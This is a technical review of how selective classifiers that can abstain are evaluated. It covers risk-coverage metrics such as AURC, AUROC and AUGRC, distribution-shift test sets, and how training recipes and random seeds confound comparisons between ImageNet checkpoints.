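# Benchmarks for selective classifiers: how training recipes and distribution shift affect comparisons of uncertainty estimates

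## What selective classification is and what can vary in a comparison

A selective classifier can decline to answer. It assigns each prediction a confidence score, gives the prediction if the score reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. When it abstains, the operator can refer a scan to a doctor, for example, or return control of a car to its driver. C. K. Chow studied the idea in 1957 for character recognition, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

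Many comparisons of selective classifiers use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Training a network on it can take days, so researchers often download checkpoints, the stored weights of trained models, from public repositories such as timm and torchvision. Each checkpoint results from a training recipe: the data, loss, treatment of labels, image augmentation, optimiser and length of training. Recipes differ between checkpoints, so an apparent advantage of a confidence score or network design may come from the recipe.

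### Coverage and selective risk

Write $s(x)$ for the confidence score of the prediction on input $x$, and $\tau$ for the threshold. The classifier answers when $s(x) \ge \tau$. (Some authors score uncertainty instead, as in *ShiftGuard* (2026), and the inequality then turns round.) Take $N$ labelled test inputs, and let $e_i$ be 1 where the prediction is wrong and 0 where it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)\ge\tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)\ge\tau]}.$$

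Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the threshold is so high that the classifier answers nothing, selective risk is 0/0. *ShiftGuard* leaves the risk undefined in this case, while *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets the selective accuracy to zero.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, with the invented confidences below. Lowering the confidence threshold past one prediction at a time gives ten points on the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage.

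| Threshold | Prediction that enters | Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk | Risk under perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.80 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.74 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 0% |
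| 0.66 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 0.57 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.45 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.38 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% |

The curve stays at zero up to 30% coverage. It jumps to 25% when the confident mistake at 0.88 is included, falls to 14.3% as three correct predictions follow, rises again at 0.57, and ends at 30%, the ordinary error rate. Abstaining more can therefore increase the share of wrong answers, as it would if a user of this classifier cut coverage from 70% to 40%.

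The last column shows what the risk would be if every correct prediction among the ten had higher confidence than every wrong one. With this ordering, a classifier with accuracy $a$ at full coverage has a selective accuracy of 1 up to coverage $a$, and of $a/c$ at any larger coverage $c$. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the actual curve and this bound the selective-classification gap. In the example, the gap is 25 percentage points at 40% coverage, 12.5 points at 80% and zero at 90%. Many studies summarize the whole curve as one number, most often the area under it (AURC).

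A selective classifier in use needs a single confidence threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between maximizing coverage under a fixed risk limit and minimizing risk at a fixed coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv solved the first problem with a probabilistic guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. They sorted a labelled sample by confidence and ran a binary search over thresholds, computing an upper bound on the true selective risk at each step. They tested the method on a network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 93.5% accuracy. When they required a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% certainty, the search returned a threshold that gave a 0.92% error rate at 78.6% coverage on about 5,000 fresh images. The guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

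### Logits, softmax and Chow's rule

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts the first class, and that class's probability, 0.84, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline confidence score. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) lists several other scores that can be computed from the logits alone, including the largest logit and the margin between the two largest. Switching scores is a post-hoc method because it doesn't change the trained model, but it can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, an input with logits of 5, 4.8 and 0 has a larger top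 logit than the first input but a much smaller MSP, about 0.55.

The 0/1 loss counts every error as 1 and every correct answer as 0. Under this loss, ranking by MSP gives the lowest possible selective risk at every coverage if the softmax output equals the true probability of each class given the input. This is called Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves a general form of it using the conditional risk of a prediction, which is its expected loss given the input. Under 0/1 loss, the conditional risk is one minus the true probability of the predicted class. The best selection rule accepts every input whose conditional risk is below some cut-off and rejects every input above it. Inputs exactly at the cut-off may require a random draw. The same rule is optimal whether the operator sets a penalty for abstaining, a maximum risk or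 a minimum coverage. The results for maximum risk and minimum coverage hold for any fixed classifier, regardless of its accuracy.

Suppose a selective classifier answers an input with a 20% chance of error and abstains on an equally frequent one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the risk without changing coverage. Such a swap is possible unless the classifier already answers the inputs with the lowest conditional risk. If the softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities, conditional risk is 1 − MSP, so sorting by MSP finds exactly those inputs.

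Trained networks do not meet the condition exactly, and how far they miss it depends on the network and its training. Even true probabilities would not bring the curve down to perfect ordering. If images of a certain kind carry one label 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the best prediction is still wrong on three in ten, and nothing in the image tells which three. Rabanser and Papernot count this irreducible ambiguity as the first of five contributions to the gap. The other four are:

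- the limits of the model class
- errors in the ordering
- the chance variation of a finite test set
- a remainder for imperfect optimisation and for test data that differ from the training data

### Ranking and calibration

Chow's rule needs only the order of the scores. More generally, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that selective accuracy stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the score. Ranking (placing correct predictions above wrong ones) is therefore a different property from calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed accuracy).

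Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, distinguish calibration from ranking with two imaginary models that predict whether a share will rise, fall or stay put. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ranking is worthless because no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct predictions. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. These confidences are poorly calibrated but rank every correct prediction above every wrong one, so an investor who acts only on confidences above 0.5 trades on 40% of the shares and is right every time.

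Which model is better depends on the coverage the investor needs. Model A has a risk of 5% at any coverage. Model B makes no mistakes up to 40% coverage but gets every further answer wrong, so its risk passes model A's at about 42% coverage and reaches 60% at full coverage. Galil and colleagues point out that calibration is what matters when a model cannot abstain, as in a daily weather forecast.

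Conversely, a selective classifier can be optimal even when its confidence scores are badly calibrated. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raising the true probability of each predicted class to the thousandth power. A confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.00004, which is far too low, but the inputs are still ranked in the same order, so the selective classifier remains optimal. Better calibration therefore does not by itself show that a classifier is better at abstaining.

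### Distribution shift and the usual test sets

So far the test inputs have come from the same source as the training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the test inputs and the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes shifts by whether the right answer is still one of the training classes. Under covariate shift it is, but the images look different: they may be blurred, come from another hospital's scanner, or show a variety of the class that was missing from the training set. Under new-class shift the images belong to none of the training classes. For a classifier trained to tell apes from bears, an unfamiliar breed of ape is a covariate shift and a meerkat is a new class. The distinction matters for abstention because the classifier may well be right about the ape,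 and a good confidence score should let its correct answers through, whereas any answer about the meerkat is wrong.

Most of the shifted test sets in this literature keep the known classes and change how they look:

- ImageNet-C: ImageNet validation photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog, in 15 types at five strengths.
- ImageNetV2: 10,000 new photographs, which its makers gathered by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
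- ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, got them wrong.
- ImageNet-R: paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet: household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds; only part of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
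- Camelyon17: microscope images of lymph-node tissue, with or without tumour, where the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data.

Even ImageNetV2, which looks like the mildest of these changes, lowers accuracy considerably. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reports a ResNet-50 that classified 80.4% of the ImageNet validation set correctly, but only 68.7% of ImageNetV2. ImageNet-A's makers filtered its images using a ResNet-50's errors, so low accuracy for that architecture is partly a result of the selection.

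### What can differ between two results

Six things can vary when two selective classifiers get different results: the test data, the metric, the confidence score, the architecture, the training recipe and the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order in which the training images arrive. To measure its effect, Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe and 100 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98% on the validation set, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and from 67.39% to 68.69% on ImageNetV2, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The seed with the highest accuracy on the validation set did not have the highest accuracy on ImageNetV2.

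*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) covers 450 runs, 50 for each pairing of three architectures with three smaller image sets, and reports standard deviations in full-coverage accuracy between 0.13 and 0.69 points. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two single checkpoints may therefore be due to chance. Selective risk at low coverage could well be noisier because it is estimated from far fewer errors. For example, a 1% error rate on 5,000 answered images is 50 mistakes.

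The training recipe is the largest bundle of the six. Five of its ingredients recur throughout the literature:

- Label smoothing trains the network on softened targets: with $K$ classes and strength $\alpha$, the true class gets $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class $\alpha/K$, which for $\alpha = 0.1$ on ImageNet means 0.9001 and 0.0001.
- Mixup overlays two training images as a weighted average and blends their labels in the same proportion.
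- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and blends the labels according to area.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.
- Pretraining means training first on another, usually larger, dataset; in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), for example, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) learns from the large ImageNet-21k collection before fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 classes.

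Papers that list the same training techniques can still train their models differently. Wightman and colleagues use Mixup and CutMix but set the target for both source images' classes to 1, or just under 1 with smoothing, instead of splitting the label between them. Label smoothing is so routine on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it, although Xia and colleagues found that it harms selective classification even where it helps accuracy.

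A comparison is confounded when something other than the factor under study also differs between the things compared. Two ResNet-50 checkpoints show how this happens. The older torchvision recipe trains for 90 passes through the data, with cropping and flipping as its only augmentation and no label smoothing, and reaches 76.1% accuracy. The longest recipe of Wightman and colleagues trains for 600 passes, adds label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, changes the loss and the optimiser, and reaches 80.4%. Suppose a researcher tries a new confidence score on the second checkpoint, compares it with MSP on the first and finds a lower selective risk. The new score may not be the cause, because the second checkpoint is already 4.3 points more accurate and the recipes also affect the logits from which the scores are computed. Running both scores on both checkpoints would separate the effect of the score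 from that of the recipe, but it would not show which part of the recipe was responsible for the recipe's effect.

Jaeger and colleagues require that a comparison of confidence scores hold architecture and training fixed, except for methods that use their own loss function or add dropout (randomly switching off units), which change the classifier as well as the score. To study the effect of training, Galil and colleagues look for pairs of released checkpoints that have the same architecture and differ in training recipe only by the method under study. The number of such pairs depends on which models other people have released.

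Comparing architectures is harder, because a shared recipe can favour one of them. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, and trained both networks with each recipe. On the ImageNet validation set, each network was more accurate than the other when both used the recipe tuned for it: ResNet-50 by 79.9% to 79.6%, and DeiT-S by 80.4% to 79.2%. On ImageNetV2, DeiT-S was more accurate with both recipes, by 0.2 points with the ResNet-50 recipe and 1.3 points with its own.

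## The scores used for comparison and how accuracy distorts them

A risk-coverage curve depends on the classifier's accuracy and on how well its confidence score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. A single-number summary of the curve must either combine accuracy and ranking in some proportion or leave one out. Training recipes often change both, so two studies of the same checkpoints can reach opposite conclusions just because they use different summaries.

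Galil and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Two classifiers each give every input the same confidence, so neither can rank its predictions. The first is wrong on 80% of inputs and the second on 20%. Lowering coverage only drops inputs at random, so both risk-coverage curves are flat, one at 80% and the other at 20%.

### AURC and its two corrections

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, defined AURC as the average selective risk over every coverage level that a test set of $N$ inputs allows:

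$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions. The two flat classifiers have AURCs of 0.8 and 0.2, because the average of a flat curve is simply the error rate. Franc and colleagues give AURC a practical reading: it is the expected selective risk if the operator picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

Even a perfect ranking leaves some area under the curve. With an error rate of $r$ at full coverage, the risk under perfect ordering is zero up to coverage $1-r$. After that, once the wrong answers make up a share $x$ of all inputs, the risk is $x/(1-r+x)$. The ideal area is therefore

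$$\text{AURC}^*=\int_0^r\frac{x}{1-r+x}\,dx=r+(1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

Geifman and colleagues checked the formula on a network with an error rate of about 29% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The exact sum over 10,000 test images was 0.04802, and the formula gave 0.04800. The ideal area is 0.478 at an error rate of 80% and 0.021 at an error rate of 20%.

Excess AURC, $\text{E-AURC}=\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*$, subtracts this unavoidable part, so a perfect ranking scores zero at any accuracy. But a useless confidence score has an excess of $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which changes with the error rate $r$. The two flat classifiers therefore score about 0.32 and 0.18, and the more accurate one still looks much better at ranking, although neither can rank.

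Cattelan and Silva divide by that quantity to get the normalised AURC:

$$\text{NAURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{r-\text{AURC}^*}.$$

NAURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, so both flat classifiers score 1. The normalization fixes only these two points, so the NAURC of a ranking between them can still vary with accuracy. Cattelan and Silva tuned every model's confidence score and still found that more accurate models tended to have lower NAURC. They interpreted this as a real effect, in which more accurate classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures.

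### AUROC, SAC and AUGRC

The definition of AUROC does not include accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. In the ten-prediction example of the previous section, seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher score in 16 of them, so AUROC is 0.76. Both flat classifiers have an AUROC of 0.5.

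Coverage at a required accuracy, which Galil and colleagues call SAC (selective accuracy constraint), is the largest coverage at which selective accuracy still meets the requirement. *SIEVES* (2026) uses the same quantity but states the requirement as a maximum risk. SAC only partly evens out differences in accuracy, although Galil and colleagues group it with AUROC as a score that does so. With perfect ranking, a classifier of accuracy $a$ meets a requirement $t > a$ at coverage $a/t$. For a 95% requirement, that is 84% coverage for a classifier with 80% accuracy and 21% for one with 20% accuracy.

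Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, start from a different risk. Their generalised risk divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just the answered ones. If a hospital's classifier processes 1,000 scans, answers 100 and gets five of those wrong, the selective risk is 5% and the generalised risk is 0.5%. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. With $\text{acc}=1-r$, it equals

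$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

AUGRC is half the probability that, on two test inputs drawn at random, the classifier either gets both wrong (the second term) or gets exactly one wrong and is more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one (the first term). With a useless confidence score, AUGRC is $\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})$, which is 0.4 and 0.1 for the flat classifiers.

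| Score | Better when | 80% errors, no ranking | 20% errors, no ranking | Ten-prediction example (30% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | lower | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.153 |
| E-AURC | lower | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.088 |
| NAURC | lower | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| SAC at 80% accuracy | higher | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| SAC at 95% accuracy | higher | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

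AURC, SAC and AUGRC are designed to combine accuracy and ranking, since an operator benefits from both. AUROC measures only ranking. E-AURC and NAURC were meant to isolate the ranking part of AURC, but only NAURC gives the two flat classifiers the same score.

### Whether AUROC rewards lower accuracy

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that AUROC allows a fair comparison only when the underlying predictions are the same. They trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Among its predictions on the 10,000 test images, they turned the $m$ correct ones with the lowest confidence into errors, leaving the confidence unchanged.

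| Correct predictions turned into errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.00438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.00439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.00456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.00605 |

At every threshold, the altered classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the original, yet its AUROC rises. Some of the altered predictions had been correct but less confident than an error, and turning them into errors removes those badly ordered pairs. AURC gets worse, as it should. Ding and colleagues add that E-AURC has the same fault as AUROC. Calculated from their figures with the formulas above, E-AURC improves from about 0.0033 in the first row to 0.0030 in the last, and NAURC improves from 0.071 to 0.041.

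Galil and colleagues reply that the experiment is artificial, because a real network that changed its prediction would almost certainly change its confidence too. They also argue that the rise in AUROC reflects a real gain. If one kept turning low-confidence correct predictions into errors until AUROC reached 1, the resulting classifier would separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, and its user could act on the confident answers without risk. Finally, they cite their survey of 523 released ImageNet models, in which the rank correlation (Spearman) between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03 and the model with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate. An earlier version of the study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), found the same correlation over 484 models.

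The argument about perfect separation is right about ranking, but an operator would gain nothing by switching to the altered classifier, because the original has the same or lower risk at every coverage. The correlation of 0.03 is good evidence that AUROC did not systematically favour inaccurate models in that collection. It is weaker evidence about any single comparison, because it averages over families with opposite trends. The correlation was −0.96 among seven ResNeXt models (convolutional networks) and +1.0 among nine CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. A recipe that raises AUROC while lowering accuracy therefore still needs a check against the risk-coverage curve.

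Much of the conflict between AUROC and risk-coverage results disappears when the classifiers are equally accurate. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which here plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of errors accepted. Ding and colleagues proved that, for two classifiers of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. The theorem does not apply to curves that cross.

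### Confident errors and crossing curves

In a hypothetical example, a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. Confidence score P ranks the errors first and tenth, while score Q ranks them fourth and fifth.

| | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Risk at 10% coverage | Risk at 30% coverage | Risk at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.303 | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| Q | 0.375 | 0.12 | 0.194 | 0% | 0% | 22% |

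P is better by AUROC and AUGRC, but Q is better by AURC. Q is the better choice for an operator who accepts only the most confident 30% of predictions, and P is the better choice for one who accepts 90%.

This is the basis of Cattelan and Silva's objection to AUROC. They tune confidence scores on held-out images, and a researcher who wants a low AURC but tunes for AUROC may end up with a score like P. NAURC avoids this because, for fixed predictions, it is a linear function of AURC and ranks confidence scores in the same order as AURC does. AUGRC is likewise a linear function of AUROC for fixed predictions. These five scores therefore rank post-hoc methods on one checkpoint in at most two orders, one given by AURC, E-AURC and NAURC, and the other by AUROC and AUGRC.

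The two orders differ because AURC and AUGRC weight confident errors differently. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2025) that AURC is a weighted error rate, in which an error that enters the answered set at coverage $c$ has weight $-\ln c$. In AUGRC the weight is $1-c$. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, an error in the most confident prediction adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error at the median, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

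Traub and colleagues consider the heavier weighting a flaw. They argue that selective risk is the chance of error once an answer has passed a particular threshold, and that averaging it over thresholds makes a few confident errors dominate. Their example on real data compares two methods on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers trains a network with an extra output for abstaining and uses that output as the confidence score. The other method runs a network several times with dropout switched on and uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which measures how widely they spread over the classes. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the dropout method had the better AURC. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors on the test set, and four of them, all in the most confident 27% of predictions, account for the first peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Both methods' most confident errors were on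 images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may amplify labelling mistakes in the test set.

Traub and colleagues re-evaluated 13 confidence scores on six datasets from the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Traub and colleagues also repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set, and significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons indicated that the rankings were stable under both metrics. Chance variation in the test images is therefore unlikely to explain the changes.

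The size of the changes varies a lot between datasets. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the two orders are almost identical. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers score rises from eighth place by AURC to third by AUGRC. On BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet, the dropout entropy score drops from fourth to ninth, although the AUGRC values of the methods in those places and between them differ by less than 2%.

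Some of the reordering also comes from differences in training. In the main comparison, the use of dropout and the size of the Deep Gamblers reward were chosen on validation data separately for each metric. The two metrics were therefore sometimes applied to different trained networks. For example, the entropy score of a Deep Gamblers network ranks seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC on BREEDS. When AUGRC is used to select the settings for both metrics, the same score ranks first by AURC and second by AUGRC. The CIFAR-10 change from eighth to third remains, so the choice of metric explains it.

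Whether AURC weights confident errors too heavily depends on how the classifier is used. Confident errors are the ones that affect a user who acts only on the most confident 5% of answers, and AURC averages the risk that such users face. AUGRC suits a developer who wants to count undetected errors per input processed and has no particular coverage in mind. Rabanser and Papernot describe AUGRC as a way to reduce the bias toward low coverage.

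An area score, such as the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), cannot settle a comparison between two models whose curves cross. Galil and colleagues compare two released models, EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, and ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer. EfficientNet has higher accuracy and better AURC, but with MSP as its confidence score it cannot reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage. The transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. Cattelan and Silva report that the transformer reaches a 2% error rate at 36.2% coverage. They also show that replacing MSP with a normalised logit corrects EfficientNet's failure, and the same checkpoint then reaches a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage.

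*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar conflict in an experiment with dropout. A policy that is better at coverages of 50–70% but worse at 80% can have the better area under the curve and still be the wrong choice for an operator who works at 80%. For operators who know the relevant range of coverages, Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the risk over that range alone, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC.

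### Estimating the scores from a finite test set

The weighting of confident errors also affects how precisely a test set can measure AURC. Zhou and colleagues define a population AURC, the value one would get from unlimited data, and study how well a sample of $n$ inputs estimates it. Sort the predictions from least to most confident and let $\rho$ be the position of an error in that order. The usual AURC calculation gives the error the weight

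$$\hat\alpha=H_n-H_{n-\rho},\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n,$$

which approximates the population weight $-\ln c$. They also study a simpler version, $-\ln(1-\rho/(n+1))$, which always gives a slightly lower AURC. Both are biased in small samples, but both converge to the population value, with an error that shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

AURC gives the most weight to errors on the most confident predictions, and a small test set estimates those weights least accurately. Zhou and colleagues show that the mean squared error of a weight is of the order of $\beta/(n(1-\beta)+1)$, where $n$ is the number of test inputs and $\beta$ is the share of the population with lower confidence. With 1,000 inputs, this error is about 0.001 at the median and about 0.5 at the 99.9th percentile.

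Zhou and colleagues split test sets of images and Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs and compared each batch estimate with the value on the full set. The estimates from both formulas approached the full value as batches grew. Franc and colleagues had proposed a third estimator, SELE, as a training loss that approximates AURC. Its estimates stayed too low, and doubling them usually gave values that were too high. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) relates the weighted form of AURC to inverse focal loss, a training loss with a similar weighting.

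Details of the calculation can also change a result:

- Ties: if many inputs have the same confidence, AURC depends on the order in which they happen to appear in the file. *ShiftGuard* removes this dependence by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group.
- Integration rule: Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, computes AUGRC by joining neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines. Taking the right-hand end of each step instead adds the error rate divided by $2n$, which can reverse a close comparison between classifiers of different accuracy.
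- Pooling: *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that one AURC over the combined predictions of five cross-validation folds can differ appreciably from the mean of five separate AURCs. Each fold's model has its own confidence scale, and pooling mixes the scales. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) computes both AURC and AUGRC within each fold of 1,000 images.

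SAC is sensitive to sampling because it depends on where a jagged accuracy-coverage curve last crosses the required accuracy. *SIEVES* notes that on a small dataset, a few answers can change the coverage at low risk.

Kuboyama asks how many test inputs a researcher must label to choose between candidates with certainty. If all candidates predict the same class for an input, its label cannot affect which of them is most accurate. It can still affect which has the best AUGRC, because the candidates may differ in their confidence in that prediction. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, the labels of inputs on which candidates disagreed were enough to settle every choice by accuracy but none by AUGRC. In ten further tests on pretrained image classifiers, finding the confidence score with the best AUGRC required 68–91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC reduced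 this to 50–67%. Verifying good selective performance therefore takes considerably more labels than verifying good accuracy.

When a test set includes images from unknown classes, one score may detect those images well while another may detect ordinary mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) lets a classifier use two scores with two thresholds and takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each coverage. The area under the resulting curve, DS-AURC, is never higher than ordinary AURC. It is an optimistic bound because the thresholds are selected using the test labels.

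### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what the operator has already decided and on whether the candidates share their predictions.

| Practical question | Score |
|---|---|
| How many inputs can the system answer if its error rate must stay below a set limit? | SAC |
| How many errors remain if staff can review a fixed share of inputs? | Selective risk at that coverage |
| Which classifier has the lowest risk per answer, if the coverage is still open? | AURC |
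| Which classifier lets through the fewest errors per input processed, if the coverage is still open? | AUGRC |
| Which checkpoint ranks its own predictions best, regardless of accuracy? | AUROC, with accuracy reported beside it |
| How close does a confidence score come to the best possible AURC for a given checkpoint? | NAURC |

A study can also report both an area and results under a fixed requirement. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) examines the identification of molecules from mass spectra. It reports a relative AURC and the coverage at several target risks, and checks on held-out data that the actual risk stays within each target.

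## Benchmarks that train every method under one protocol

The most direct way to keep training recipes from distorting a comparison is for one research team to retrain every method on the same data with the same architecture and, as far as possible, the same schedule and augmentation. A difference between two results should then come from the methods. This works well for confidence scores that don't change the classifier, but less well for methods that add an output to the network or change the loss, because these are partly training recipes themselves.

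### Results copied from earlier papers

Before such benchmarks existed, researchers often compared a new method with published results for competing methods. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) did this on CIFAR-10, using the same settings as the earlier papers. Its method, like Deep Gamblers, gives the network an extra output for abstaining. SelectiveNet adds a separate selection output, and the last column uses the MSP of an ordinary network.

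| Coverage | Self-adaptive training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.37% | 3.49% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 1.93% | 2.19% | 2.43% | 2.89% |

The confidence score does not affect the error rate at 100% coverage, yet error rates there differ by up to 0.74 percentage points. Some of the advantage at 90% coverage therefore probably comes from more accurate classifiers rather than better abstention.

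Jaeger and colleagues later trained Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10 themselves. They kept the loss and its main setting but used a slightly smaller network, a different learning-rate schedule, no dropout, and cutout augmentation, which blanks out part of each training image. The error rate fell from 6.12% to 4.94% at full coverage and from 2.19% to 1.37% at 90% coverage. The improvement at 90% coverage, 0.82 percentage points, is about three times the published gap between self-adaptive training and Deep Gamblers at that coverage. Comparing the new Deep Gamblers result with the published one for self-adaptive training would therefore reverse the ranking of the two methods.

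### FD-Shifts and the softmax baseline

Jaeger and colleagues ran this experiment as part of FD-Shifts, a benchmark that brings together confidence scores from research fields with separate tests. The main competitors of MSP were:

- ConfidNet, which keeps the body of a trained classifier and adds a second network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class.
- The abstention output of Deep Gamblers.
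- A confidence output that DeVries and Taylor train together with the classifier.
- Several scores from 50 passes through the network with dropout switched on, including the MSP of the averaged probabilities.
- The largest logit, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Both come from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

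The first three had never been compared with one another, although they are technically similar.

The benchmark uses six datasets: iWildCam, BREEDS, Camelyon17, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographed house-number digits. The convolutional networks are a small custom network for SVHN, VGG-13 for the two CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for the rest. Most results are averages over five training runs. Camelyon17 results use ten runs because they vary so much, and BREEDS results use two.

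Research on unfamiliar inputs usually tests whether a score can distinguish outliers from images in the training distribution. Jaeger and colleagues object that this is not what a user needs. The test rewards a score for rejecting a correct prediction on an ape of an unfamiliar breed, and for accepting a wrong one when the classifier mistakes a familiar bear for an ape. It is also unclear how much an image must differ from the training data to count as an outlier. FD-Shifts therefore counts every wrong prediction as a failure, whether the image is ordinary, blurred, from another hospital or of an unknown class. Its main metric is AURC.

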